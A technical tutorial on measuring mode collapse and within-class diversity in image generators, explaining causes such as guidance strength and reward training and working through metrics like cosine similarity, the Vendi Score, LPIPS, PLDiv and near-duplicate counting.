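# Detecting Mode Collapse and Low Within-Class Diversity in Generated Images

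## Mode collapse within a class and how images are compared

Mode collapse is a failure in which a generative model's outputs vary much less than the data it should have learned. In statistics, a mode is a peak in a probability distribution. Among photographs of dogs, a mode might be a common kind of picture, such as a beagle sitting on a lawn. A collapsed generator produces most of its pictures from a few modes and rarely produces the others, though each picture may look excellent on its own. In *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them*, Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe that poor diversity, unlike poor quality, is hard to detect by eye and needs its own measurements.

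An image generator turns random numbers into a picture. A class-conditional generator also takes a label from a fixed list, such as "beagle", while a text-to-image generator takes a written prompt. The label or prompt sets the subject, and the random numbers determine whatever it leaves open, such as the pose, the background, the light and which dog appears. The computer derives those random numbers from a single number called a seed, so a new seed should give a new picture of the same subject. When a class collapses, the random numbers lose most of their effect, and different seeds lead to nearly the same image.

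### Missing classes, repetition within a class, and copying

A generator trained on 100,000 photographs of 100 dog breeds, with 1,000 of each breed, might never produce an otterhound, giving a more common breed instead whenever a user requests one. Researchers can find a missing class like this by running a breed classifier over the outputs and counting the images of each breed.

The same generator might instead produce all 100 breeds, every one recognisable, but give 500 beagles that all sit on the same lawn and face left with the same tilt of the head. The breed classifier would label all 500 correctly, so its results would not reveal the repetition. In *Black-Box Diagnosis and Calibration on GAN Intra-Mode Collapse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021) call missing classes inter-mode collapse and repetition within a class intra-mode collapse. For example, a generator of handwritten digits may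 never produce a 7, or may produce every digit in only a few styles. They point out that classifier-based measures can, by definition, detect only inter-mode collapse.

Memorisation, the reproduction of training images, is a different fault from mode collapse. A generator that returned each of its 1,000 training photographs of beagles equally often would copy everything yet still show the full variety of the training set. Dombrowski and colleagues use a model that has memorised every training image as the ideal case when they define their measure of diversity. A collapsed generator, however, may repeat a beagle that appears in no training photograph. The two faults can also occur together, as when a generator returns one training photograph 500 times. High similarity among the generated images therefore reveals repetition, but detecting copying requires a search through the training set.

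### Where the repetition comes from

The term mode collapse comes from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which led image generation before diffusion models. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator scores each one as real or fake. In the basic design, the score for one image does not depend on the others, so the generator can score well with a narrow range of convincing images. One early remedy had the discriminator judge whole batches, so that it could treat repetition as a sign of fake images. But in 2021, Wu and colleagues sampled leading GANs for faces and vehicles and still found dense clusters of images with nearly the same identity.

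Current generators are mostly diffusion models or close relatives. They start from random noise and turn it into an image over many small steps. Here a common source of lost variety is a setting that users choose, the strength of classifier-free guidance. At each step the network computes a direction in which to change the image, once with the prompt and once without it, and guidance combines the two:

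guided direction = γ × (direction with the prompt) + (1 − γ) × (direction without the prompt)

At γ = 1, guidance uses only the prompted direction. Larger values exaggerate the difference between the prompted and unprompted directions. For example, if the prompted direction would raise some number in the image by 2 and the unprompted one by 1, then γ = 4 raises it by 4 × 2 − 3 × 1 = 5. The images match the prompt better and look sharper, but according to *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026), guidance also concentrates probability on the dominant modes and suppresses the rare ones among images from the same prompt.

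Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, analyse how far guidance narrows a class, using a simplified mathematical model in which the prompted images form several clusters and the unprompted images form a single broad one. In this model, guidance exaggerates the features of each cluster and pulls the samples towards one prototypical image, the one the generator would produce from noise set to zero. That pull has a limit, however strong the guidance. The researchers tested the prediction on FLUX-Klein-9B, a large text-to-image model, with prompts whose images split about evenly between two versions at γ = 1, such as a subject facing left or right. They ran 512 starting noises at every guidance strength. The version that matched the prototype took a growing share as guidance rose, but the other version still appeared.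 Strong guidance on its own thus narrows a class without reducing it to one picture. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) also reports that two measures of variety fell in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older model, as the guidance weight rose from 3.5 to 7.5.

Repetition gets much worse when a model trains on its own output. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) found that repeated rounds of this training, with only modest guidance, soon made the samples within each class nearly identical.

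Users often fine-tune a generator on a handful of images to teach it one particular object or animal. *Per-Query Visual Concept Learning* (2025) notes that this also tends to reduce variety as training goes on, and *APT* (2025) describes the typical symptom as images with overly similar compositions. In *T-LoRA*, Soboleva, Alanov and colleagues (2025) studied the extreme case of a single training image. They fine-tuned the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion XL with LoRA, a technique that trains a small add-on to the network's weights, and limited training to different parts of the denoising process, which runs from step 1,000 (pure noise) to step 0 (the finished image). Training on the noisiest steps, from 1,000 down to 800, quickly made the model reproduce the pose and background of the training photograph. Training only on steps below 500 kept the scenes rich but lost the shape of the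 object. An owner who fine-tunes on one photograph of a dog on a red sofa will therefore probably get images of the dog in the same position on the same sofa.

In this case repetition and copying occur together. The evidence for lost variety comes mainly from inspecting sample images, since the paper's main scores measure resemblance to the object and agreement with the prompt. With the largest add-on tested, Soboleva and colleagues' remedy raised prompt agreement from 0.232 to 0.256 and left resemblance almost unchanged (0.901 against 0.900). This is consistent with the model no longer repeating one scene, but neither score measures how much the images differ from each other.

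### Training on preference scores

Reinforcement learning can make a generator's images less varied, even when the training prompts are plentiful. Developers adjust the generator to score higher on a reward model, a network trained to predict which images people prefer. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used method, the generator makes a group of images for each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

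Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, explain why this leads to repetition. The reward model scores each image alone, so an image earns nothing for being different from its neighbours. Suppose the images for one prompt fall into several modes, where mode k has share w and average reward r. The share then changes at the rate

w × (r − average reward over all modes)

A small advantage in score compounds during training and can nearly eliminate the lower-scoring mode. Suppose images of sitting beagles score 0.82, images of running beagles score 0.80, and each mode starts with half the images. The ratio of sitting to running then grows as e^(0.02t), where t is training time. Sitting beagles make up 88 per cent of the images by t = 100 and 98 per cent by t = 200.

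The equation is an idealisation, but the experiments show the same drift. After GRPO training, a prompt for a photo of a cute young woman gave nearly identical facial expressions and viewpoints. The GRPO baseline ran without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, because that penalty slows the gain in quality, and omitting it favours a strong effect. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, tested GRPO with and without the penalty on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the penalty prevented little of the loss in diversity. The Vendi Score, an effective number of distinct images, fell from 72.7 to 36.2 without the penalty and to 39.1 with it. Reward rose from 0.17 to about 0.74 in both runs.

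Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, attribute what they call preference mode collapse to biases in reward models, which may favour smooth, glossy pictures. They wrote 3,200 prompts that explicitly request different identities, styles, layouts and tones. When they trained the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for such models, the reward rose from 0.310 to 0.367 while a score for coverage of artistic styles fell from 0.179 to 0.044. Because the prompts differ, this result concerns sameness across requests, such as when prompts for an ink drawing and an oil painting produce images with the same finish. A generator could fail this test and still produce varied images of beagles, or pass it and produce beagles that all look alike. Not every form of reward training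 reduces style coverage. With SRPO, another method in the same comparison, style coverage rose to 0.234, although the reward fell to 0.296.

A model can also produce similar images for different requests when it does not recognise the words. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied the commercial system Midjourney and found "default images", which closely resemble each other despite coming from unrelated prompts. The Tagalog words for child, dog and fire produced overlapping sets of these images. One recurring picture, a woman with a bird on her head, appeared for a range of unrelated prompts. The researchers then searched 757,728 images that Midjourney users had made from prompts of up to 25 characters. They grouped images that looked alike and discarded every group whose prompts shared words or meaning. The remaining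 4,715 groups held just under 5 per cent of the images. Because the search covered only short prompts and the groups are candidates that depend on the chosen thresholds, this figure is not a rate for Midjourney as a whole. A user who types the Tagalog word for dog may get no dog, so default images are closer to a missing class than to repetition within one.

### From a picture to a vector

To test for repetition, a researcher needs to measure how similar two images are. Comparing pixels works badly because shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes a large share of the pixel values, though any viewer would call it the same picture. Simonen and colleagues tried pixel comparison and several other measures before choosing feature vectors from the network CLIP, which gave the most coherent groups.

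A feature vector is the list of numbers that a pretrained network, called the feature extractor, produces for an image. These networks were trained for other purposes. Inception classifies photographs, CLIP matches images with captions, and DINOv2 learns from images without labels. For a diversity test, researchers keep the network's weights fixed and take the vector from a late layer, often several hundred numbers long. Images with similar content tend to get similar vectors, but what counts as similar depends on the network, so scores from different extractors are not interchangeable.

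The next step scales each vector to length one. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and dividing every entry by it leaves only the direction. Cosine similarity is then the dot product of two scaled vectors: multiply matching entries and add up the results. In one formula, for vectors a and b,

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

Suppose a toy extractor gives three numbers per image. A beagle sitting on a lawn gets a = (2, 1, 2), another sitting beagle gets b = (2, 2, 1), and a beagle running on a beach gets c = (1, −2, 2). Each has length √9 = 3. Scaling turns a into (0.667, 0.333, 0.667) and b into (0.667, 0.667, 0.333). Their similarity is

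0.667 × 0.667 + 0.333 × 0.667 + 0.667 × 0.333 ≈ 0.889

The same calculation gives 4/9, or 0.444, for a and c, and 0 for b and c. A value of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 means that they are at right angles, and −1 means that they are opposite. If the extractor had given (4, 2, 4) for the first image, the similarities would be the same, because that vector points in the same direction.

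Some papers report distances instead, and they define distance in different ways. Simonen and colleagues use one minus the cosine, which makes the two sitting beagles 0.111 apart, just above the limit of 0.1 at which their procedure stops merging images. Wu and colleagues divide the angle by 180 degrees. The angle between a and b is about 27 degrees, so the distance by this definition is 0.15.

A set of n images has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 for the toy set and 4,950 for 100 images. Many diversity scores start from the similarity matrix, a square table of the similarities between images. *InGuard* (2026) builds this matrix from DINOv2 vectors scaled to length one and computes a Vendi Score from it. *Controllable Diverse Sampling through Pullback Directions* (2026) also uses DINOv2 but takes the plain average over pairs.

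### What to fix before testing

A similarity score describes a set of images, and the set depends on much besides the generator.

The class or prompt must stay the same, word for word. *GeoDiv* (2026), a framework for measuring geographical diversity, found that small differences in wording change the images, and that some models are more sensitive to this than others. Some commercial systems also rewrite prompts without showing the user, which can add variety that does not come from the image model itself.

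Every image in a set needs its own seed, since a repeated seed can create a duplicate that isn't caused by collapse. When researchers compare two versions of a model, they should use the same list of seeds for both, although images can still change when the seed doesn't. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, ran six text-to-image models with prompt and seed fixed, and compared images generated alone with images generated in a batch. Exact reruns produced bit-identical images, but changing the batch or graphics processor usually changed the image. For Emu3.5, none of 100 batched images was identical to its solo version, and their structural similarity averaged about 0.60, where 1 means identical. For Stable Diffusion XL, the changes were slight. Most altered images were equally valid, so the effect need not make a class look more or less varied. Even so, a fair before-and-after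 test keeps the batch size, numerical precision and hardware constant and reports them.

Conde and colleagues also ran models without random sampling, so the program always chose the most likely next piece of the image. In this mode, repeating a prompt on an unchanged set-up returns the same image every time. A diversity test would then show total collapse caused by the decoding setting.

Guidance strength needs the same care, and so does the formula that defines it. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* writes the weights as 1 + β and −β, so its β = 3 is the same setting as γ = 4 above. Typical values also differ between models. Conde and colleagues used guidance from 1.0 (off) for Qwen-Image-2.1 to 7.5 for Stable Diffusion XL, and comparing variety at those settings would mix the effect of the model with that of guidance.

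Small sets of images give unstable scores, though they can reveal severe collapse. Dombrowski and colleagues remark that the same image appearing three times in ten samples is already a strong warning. Finer comparisons need more images. *GeoDiv* repeated its measurements with sets of 10 to 250 images and found that its rankings of countries were stable from about 100 images upwards. Although that threshold is specific to *GeoDiv*'s score, 100 images per class, with the same number for every model, is a sensible starting point.

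Finally, the test needs a reference set of real images from the same class, because some classes naturally vary less than others. Dalmatians, for example, look more alike than mongrels do. Suppose the generated beagles have an average similarity of 0.70. If real beagles average 0.68, the generator has lost almost no diversity by this measure, but if they average 0.45, it has lost a great deal. Both sets must go through the same feature extractor because, as Dombrowski and colleagues found, common extractors make even real collections look less varied than they are.

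## Average similarity and the effective number of images in a class

The simplest test for repetition compares the images of a class two at a time and averages the results. In *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, Odena, Olah and Shlens (2017) ran one of the first such tests on GANs they had trained to generate all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They already measured how often a classifier labelled the generated images correctly, but a generator that had memorised one photograph per class would do very well on that measure.

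The researchers compared pairs of images using MS-SSIM (multi-scale structural similarity), an index that matches brightness, contrast and local patterns at the same positions in both images, at several scales. People usually use it to measure how much compression has damaged a picture. Values run from 0 to 1, and higher values mean that two images look more alike. For each class, the researchers averaged the index over 100 random pairs.

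Real photographs averaged 0.05 across all classes, and generated images averaged 0.18. The least varied class of real photographs scored 0.25, and Odena and colleagues used that value as their cut-off. Of the 1,000 generated classes, 847 scored below it, and the researchers called these comparable in diversity to real data. This cut-off is lenient because it compares every generated class with the least varied real one. If photographs of beagles average 0.05, generated beagles could reach 0.24, almost five times as high, and still pass. A stricter test would compare each generated class with real photographs of the same class.

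A low average also does not mean that the images are good. The classifier recognised only about 10 per cent of the generated images, against 81 per cent of real ones. Its accuracy was 1 per cent or less for 74 per cent of the classes at or above the cut-off, so in these early GANs the collapsed classes usually had poor image quality too.

The test can also detect collapse during training. The average index tended to fall over time in classes that trained well, but rose in a class that collapsed. When Odena and colleagues trained the same model on more classes at once, from 10 to 100, the average for the first ten classes soon rose above 0.25.

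They conceded that they were "abusing" an index meant for comparing a compressed picture with its original, but noted that pairs with higher values did look more alike and that the values did not cluster around 0. The second point is weak for the real photographs, because their average of 0.05 makes it hard to tell one varied class from another. The index also compares images position by position, so if a generator repeats the same dog but moves it a third of the way across the frame, the two images can score as if they were different pictures.

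Khader, Müller-Franzes and colleagues (2023), in *Denoising diffusion probabilistic models for 3D medical image generation*, applied the index to three-dimensional brain scans, averaging over 1,000 pairs. A GAN scored 0.9996, and its scans were often identical. A diffusion model scored 0.8557, much closer to the 0.8095 of real scans. The result is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns one GAN at a low resolution. However, even the real scans scored far above the ImageNet cut-off of 0.25, because brains look alike, so no fixed cut-off can work for every subject.

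Saad, Rehmani and O’Reilly (2023), in *Assessing Intra-class Diversity and Quality of Synthetically Generated Images*, also found that scores depend heavily on what the images show. They trained a small GAN separately on chest X-rays, retinal scans and each of ten kinds of clothing. The generated X-rays scored as more varied than the real ones, and the generated retinal scans as less varied.

### Mean pairwise similarity

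Current tests usually replace MS-SSIM with the cosine similarity between feature vectors, which depends less on exact position. Let u₁, …, uₙ be the feature vectors of n images, each scaled to length one. The mean pairwise similarity S is

S = (sum of uᵢ · uⱼ over all i ≠ j) / (n(n − 1))

The sum and the count n(n − 1) both include every pair twice, once in each order. For the toy set of three beagles, with pairwise similarities of 0.889, 0.444 and 0, S is 0.444.

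There is a quicker way to get the same number. Let m be the mean of the n vectors and ‖m‖ its length. The sum of the vectors is nm, and its squared length is its dot product with itself. Multiplying that out gives every possible dot product between two of the vectors:

n²‖m‖² = sum of uᵢ · uⱼ over all i and j, including i = j

The n terms with i = j each equal 1, because the vectors have length one. Taking them away leaves n²‖m‖² − n for the pairs of different images. Dividing by n(n − 1) then gives

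S = (n‖m‖² − 1) / (n − 1)

In the toy set, the mean vector is (0.556, 0.111, 0.556) and its squared length is 0.6296. The formula gives (3 × 0.6296 − 1)/2 = 0.444, as before. For 10,000 images, the formula replaces almost 50 million dot products with one average of 10,000 vectors.

For a given number of images, S depends only on the length of the mean vector, which is shorter when the image vectors point in different directions and partly cancel out. This is a weakness, because two sets of the same size with equally long means get the same S even if their images are arranged differently.

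Suppose four images of beagles form two pairs of exact copies, and images from different pairs have similarity 0. Two of the six pairings have similarity 1, so S = 2/6 = 1/3. Four images of different beagles, with a similarity of 1/3 between any two, also give S = 1/3. The mean vector has length 0.707 in both sets, even though half the images in the first set are redundant and none in the second are.

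### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took a remedy from ecology. Ecologists describe the diversity of a habitat by an effective number of species, the exponential of the entropy of the species' shares. A wood with equal numbers of oaks and birches has an effective number of 2. If oaks make up 90 per cent of the trees, the effective number is

exp(−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.38

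The wood still has two species, but it is not much more diverse than a wood of oaks alone.

Images do not come sorted into species, so Friedman and Dieng get the shares from the similarity matrix K, which has 1s on its diagonal. They divide every entry by n and find the eigenvalues of the result. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches one of its eigenvectors, the special vectors that it does not turn. For a matrix of cosine similarities divided by n, the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ are never negative and add up to 1, so they can stand in for the shares of species:

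Vendi Score = exp(−sum of λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where 0 ln 0 counts as 0. The score is 1 if all the images are identical and n if all the similarities between them are 0.

The two sets of beagles show how this works. For the two pairs of copies, K is

```
1  1  0  0
1  1  0  0
0  0  1  1
0  0  1  1
```

Multiplying K by the vector (1, 1, 0, 0) gives (2, 2, 0, 0), so 2 is an eigenvalue. The vector (0, 0, 1, 1) also has eigenvalue 2, while (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) both have eigenvalue 0. Dividing the eigenvalues by n = 4 gives 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0. The Vendi Score is exp(½ ln 2 + ½ ln 2) = 2, which is the number of different pictures.

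For the four different beagles, every entry off the diagonal is 1/3. Multiplying K by (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2 in every place. Multiplying it by (1, −1, 0, 0) gives 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 times the same vector, and two more vectors behave in the same way. After division by 4, the eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, and the Vendi Score is

exp(½ ln 2 + ½ ln 6) = √12 ≈ 3.46

The gap can be much wider in a larger set. Suppose a generator makes 100 images of beagles, of which 50 are copies of one picture and the other 50 have a similarity of 0 to that picture and to each other. The mean pairwise similarity is 0.247, and the Vendi Score is 14.1. If every pair had a similarity of 0.247, the mean would be the same, but the Vendi Score would be 54.1.

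Friedman and Dieng found an example of this among programs that generate molecules. They compared samples of 2,500 molecules by the Vendi Score and by average dissimilarity, the usual measure in that field. One program, a hidden Markov model, ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but last by the Vendi Score. Its molecules differed considerably on average, but they included clusters of exact or near copies. The two measures can also agree closely. For generated microscope images of microtubules, the protein filaments inside cells, average similarity and the Vendi Score had an absolute correlation of 0.98.

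Friedman and Dieng also used Inception features to score image generators trained on a single kind of subject. Real photographs of cats had a Vendi Score of 15.12. Images from the diffusion model ADM scored 13.09, the lowest of three generators, even though ADM had the largest share of images that resembled real ones. Its score was about 13 per cent lower than that of the photographs, which is well short of collapse.

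In another experiment, two GANs each produced all 1,000 combinations of three handwritten digits, but their scores still differed (746.7 and 866.6, against 943.7 for the training data). The similarity between two images was computed from the class probabilities that a classifier assigned to them, so two different drawings of the same digits counted as nearly identical if the classifier labeled both with high confidence. The result is therefore weak evidence about variety within a class.

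### Reading the effective number

A Vendi Score of 15 means that a set is as diverse as 15 images with a similarity of 0 to one another. Images of one class rarely have similarities that low, so the score is not a count of the different pictures a person would find. If 100 beagle images all have a similarity of 0.70 to each other, the score is only 7.2, though no two are copies. At a similarity of 0.45, it is 24.3. Scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing sets with the same feature extractor and the same number of images. Ratios between such scores are meaningful. The fall from 72.7 to 36.2 that Liu, Li and colleagues measured after reward training meant a loss of half the effective number of images.

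Friedman and Dieng warn that every set looks diverse if the similarity function is too sensitive, and none does if it is not sensitive enough. They add that random noise can get a high score, because the score is computed without comparing the images to real ones. The score should therefore be used alongside a measure of image quality.

The standard Vendi Score belongs to a family in which a number q, called the order, sets how much weight the common pictures get:

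Vendi Score of order q = (sum of λᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

As q approaches 1, the score of order q approaches the standard score. A small q gives more weight to rare images. As q goes to infinity, the score approaches 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. Order 2 is easy to compute because it doesn't require finding the eigenvalues. The sum of their squares equals the average squared entry of K, and the score is 1 divided by that average.

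| Score | Two pairs of copies | Four images, all at similarity 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise similarity | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Vendi Score, order 0.5 | 2 | 3.73 |
| Vendi Score, order 1 (standard) | 2 | 3.46 |
| Vendi Score, order 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Vendi Score, infinite order | 2 | 2 |

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) recommends an order between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and the infinite order for detecting duplication and memorisation, because the infinite order is the most sensitive to duplicates. However, a low score of infinite order does not prove that a single class contains duplicates, because images of one class always share some resemblance. The largest eigenvalue is 1/2 in both of the sets above, but it comes from copies in one set and from a general resemblance among four different beagles in the other.

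### LPIPS and the spread around a prototype

Many papers report LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). Despite its name, LPIPS is a distance, so higher values mean that two images look less alike. It compares the two images' activations in a pretrained network at several layers, position by position, so it is more sensitive to layout than a comparison of single vectors from a late layer. The average LPIPS over pairs can be read like mean pairwise similarity, except that higher values mean more diversity, and it can hide copies in the same way.

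Plotting all the distances is more informative than averaging them, because copies appear as a bump near zero. Dushenev, Karpov and colleagues did this in *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks* (2026) for two rare classes, a disease visible in chest X-rays and cracks in magnetic tiles. They fine-tuned the text-to-image model FLUX.2-dev on about 50 real images of each class and generated about 1,000 more, changing only the seed. The distribution of LPIPS distances between generated images was slightly shifted from that of real images but had a similar shape, and the researchers concluded that there was no mode collapse.

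The plots rule out a severe collapse, in which most distances would be close to zero. Milder repetition could escape notice, because if one picture made up a tenth of the 1,000 images, only 1 per cent of the pairs would be identical. Copying from the training set would be just as hard to spot. A generator that reproduced its 50 training images equally often would match the real distribution of distances almost exactly, with only about 2 per cent of pairs at distance zero.

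Another approach measures how the images of a class spread around a typical example. *BLENDER* (Kolf, Tezcan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for generating more varied images of birds and cars with Stable Diffusion 1.5. To check the method, the researchers built a prototype for each class by averaging the CLIP vectors of its real training images and scaling the result to length one. They then measured the cosine similarity of every image to its class prototype. A lower mean indicates that the images are farther from the prototype, and the researchers interpreted a larger standard deviation as greater diversity within the class.

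| Images (varied backgrounds) | Mean similarity to prototype | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, real | 0.9033 | 0.0437 |
| Cars, plain prompt | 0.8735 | 0.0523 |
| Cars, BLENDER | 0.8579 | 0.0590 |
| Birds, real | 0.9165 | 0.0378 |
| Birds, plain prompt | 0.8823 | 0.0374 |
| Birds, BLENDER | 0.8584 | 0.0472 |

For real images, mean similarity to the prototype is closely related to the mean pairwise similarity, S. The average similarity of a set of unit vectors to the direction of their own mean, m, is exactly ‖m‖, and S is close to ‖m‖² when the set is large. The real cars' mean of 0.9033 therefore corresponds to a mean pairwise similarity of roughly 0.82. This relationship doesn't hold for generated images, because the prototype comes from other images. A low mean could reflect new backgrounds, but it could equally reflect cars that no longer look like the right model.

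The standard deviation is a poor guide to diversity because it measures how much the images vary in their distance from the prototype but not in their direction from it. If a generator made only two pictures of a car, each 75 times, with similarities to the prototype of 0.95 and 0.85, the standard deviation would be 0.05, higher than the 0.0437 of the real cars. If it made 150 different cars that all lay equally far from the prototype, the standard deviation would be 0. By this measure, even the plain prompts gave more varied cars than the real photographs, although Kolf and colleagues describe plain-prompt images as visually homogeneous. They computed the figures across all classes together, so differences between classes may contribute to the spread.

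### A score based on gaps between images

*PLDiv* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) uses topology, the mathematics of how shapes connect. Each image is a point in feature space, and a ball grows around every point at the same speed. Each point starts as its own group, and when balls from two groups touch, the groups merge. Going from n groups to one takes n − 1 mergers. Each merger's lifetime is the distance between the two points whose balls touched. PLDiv is a quarter of the sum of the squared lifetimes.

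The lifetimes can be found without simulating the balls, because they equal the lengths of the links in the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects all the points. For feature vectors of length one, the squared straight-line distance between two images is 2 − 2 × (cosine similarity). The tree for the two pairs of copies has links with squared lengths of 0, 0 and 2, so PLDiv is 2/4 = 0.5. The tree for the four different beagles has three links with a squared length of 4/3 each, so PLDiv is 1, and it separates the two sets as the Vendi Score does.

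Exact copies affect the Vendi Score but not PLDiv. A copy joins its original at distance zero and adds nothing to the PLDiv sum. A set with 499 copies of one beagle picture and a single unrelated beagle picture therefore has a PLDiv of 0.5, the same as a set with one of each. The Vendi Score would be 1.01 for the first set and 2 for the second. This is a serious drawback of PLDiv as a test for mode collapse, where the usual problem is that one picture appears far too often.

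Ba and colleagues encountered this problem in an experiment with text. Human annotators rated the diversity of sets of ten story endings, and 58.1 per cent of the sets contained exact duplicates. PLDiv matched these ratings less closely than it matched the ratings for two other writing tasks, but the match improved after the researchers removed the duplicates.

PLDiv did better with near copies. Ba and colleagues took sets of 400 written instructions and replaced up to three-quarters of each set with close neighbours of the remaining instructions. Of the scores they compared, PLDiv followed the loss of distinct instructions most closely. It also came first in a test on sets of 750 coloured digits, but there they varied the number of digit classes, so the test was about missing classes. Both results are indirect evidence about repetition within a class of images.

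### How much the scores vary by chance

Scores vary slightly from one set of seeds to another, and a comparison between two generators has to allow for that. Dividing the standard deviation of the pairwise similarities by the square root of the number of pairs does not give a valid standard error for their mean, because the pairs share images and so are not independent. In a set of 100 images, one odd beagle lowers the similarity of all 99 pairs it belongs to. If the similarities of the 4,950 pairs have a standard deviation of 0.10, the formula gives an incorrect standard error of 0.0014.

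To get a better estimate, work out each image's average similarity to all the others. Replacing one image changes S by about 2/n times the change in that image's average, since each pair contains two images. The standard error is therefore about

2 × (standard deviation of the images' averages) / √n

If those averages have a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error is 2 × 0.05/10 = 0.01, seven times the naive estimate. A difference of 0.02 between two generators could then easily be due to chance, even though it would look decisive with the naive standard error.

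Odena and colleagues' use of 100 random pairs per class largely avoids the problem if the pool of images was large, because few pairs then share an image. The index had a standard deviation of about 0.08 among the generated pairs of a class, so each class average has a standard error of about 0.08/√100 = 0.008, which is small compared with the gap between 0.05 and 0.18. However, this method uses up to 200 images, and all the pairs among far fewer images could give as good an estimate.

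The bootstrap, a standard way to estimate errors, needs an adjustment here. It draws n images from the original n with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times. Some images come up twice in a draw, and each then forms a pair with itself at a similarity of 1. The procedure has invented duplicates that the generator never made. Two places in a resample hold the same image with probability 1/n, so the average score rises from S to

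S + (1 − S)/n

With S = 0.45, the increase is 0.0055 for 100 images and 0.0275 for 20 images.

Resampling distorts the Vendi Score more. Friedman and Dieng prove that the score treats two identical images as one image with double weight. When 100 images are resampled with replacement, the resample contains about 63 different images on average. If the original 100 had nothing in common, their Vendi Score would be 100, but a typical resample would score about 57. An interval built from such resamples might not contain the original score.

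A safer method is to generate several batches of the same size with new seeds and measure how much the score varies between them. There are often too few real photographs to do the same with them, but a researcher can draw smaller subsets without replacement, so that no image appears twice, and compare these with generated sets of equal size.

Unlike the effective number of images, mean pairwise similarity has the same expected value at any sample size, because it is an average over pairs of different images. Saad and colleagues computed MS-SSIM and cosine distance on a quarter, a half, three-quarters and all of their images and found no significant effect of sample size. They suggest that limited diversity or the small 28 × 28 images may explain this, but an average over pairs should behave this way anyway. The average varies less between samples when they contain more images, and Saad and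 colleagues recommend at least a few hundred.

The Vendi Score, by contrast, tends to increase with the number of images in the set. The values below are for sets in which every pair of images has a similarity of 0.70.

| Number of images | Mean pairwise similarity | Vendi Score | Vendi Score, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | 7.2 | 2.02 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 8.9 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 14.6 | 2.04 |

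A researcher who compared 1,000 generated images of beagles with 100 real ones could therefore find the generator's output twice as diverse as the real images, even if the two were equally varied.

With cosine similarity, the growth eventually stops, because the Vendi Score cannot exceed the number of entries in a feature vector. Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, measured how the score grows with the number of images, using random ImageNet photographs and 768-entry DINOv2 vectors. The score had almost settled by 5,000 images with cosine similarity, but with a Gaussian similarity, which falls off exponentially with the squared distance between vectors, it was still rising noticeably at 20,000, about the largest set for which researchers usually compute it.

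For such cases, Ospanov and Farnia propose a truncated Vendi Score, which keeps only the t largest eigenvalues and spreads the sum of the rest evenly among them. With t = 10,000, the truncated score settled shortly after 10,000 images. The order-2 score needed no truncation. It nearly settled with fewer than 10,000 images under both kinds of similarity, and Ospanov and Farnia prove that it converges for any similarity function the Vendi Score allows.

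Their guarantee is little help for a set of 100 images. It limits the error in 1/√(order-2 score), a quantity between 0 and 1. At 95 per cent confidence the limit is √(32 ln 40 / n), which is 0.08 for n = 20,000 but 1.09 for n = 100, too large to rule out any value. The actual error is probably much smaller than the limit, but the only way to estimate it for a single class is to score repeated batches. The standard Vendi Score of 100 images is best treated as a property of that set and compared with the scores of other sets of 100.

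## Counting near-duplicate images

Counting near-duplicates looks directly for the copies that an average similarity can hide, and shows which images repeat. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of images in the class.
2. Choose a threshold above which two images count as the same picture for practical purposes.
3. Link every pair above the threshold, and treat all images that connect through links as one group.
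4. Report the share of images that have at least one duplicate, and the size of the largest group.

Six images of beagles, A to F, form 15 pairs. Suppose only three pairs have a similarity above the threshold of 0.90: A and B (0.96), B and C (0.92), and D and E (0.97). Linking these pairs puts A, B and C in one group and D and E in another, and leaves F alone. Five of the six images (83 per cent) have a near-duplicate, and the largest group contains half the images.

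The share of images with a duplicate rises with the size of the set. If a generator chose evenly among 1,000 distinct pictures, about 9 per cent of the images in a set of 100 would have a duplicate, compared with about 39 per cent in a set of 500. The proportion of pairs above the threshold would average 1 in 1,000 at either size, so it is the better figure for comparing sets of different sizes.

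### How linking can join different pictures

Images A and C belong to the same group because both resemble B, even if their own similarity is only 0.80. A similarity of 0.90 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees between two feature vectors. Two links can therefore span 52 degrees, a similarity of 0.62, and three can span 78 degrees, a similarity of 0.22. A generator that made beagles with their heads at every angle from left to right could produce one large group whose first and last members face opposite ways. A bigger sample makes this more likely, because the extra images can link pictures that would otherwise stay separate.

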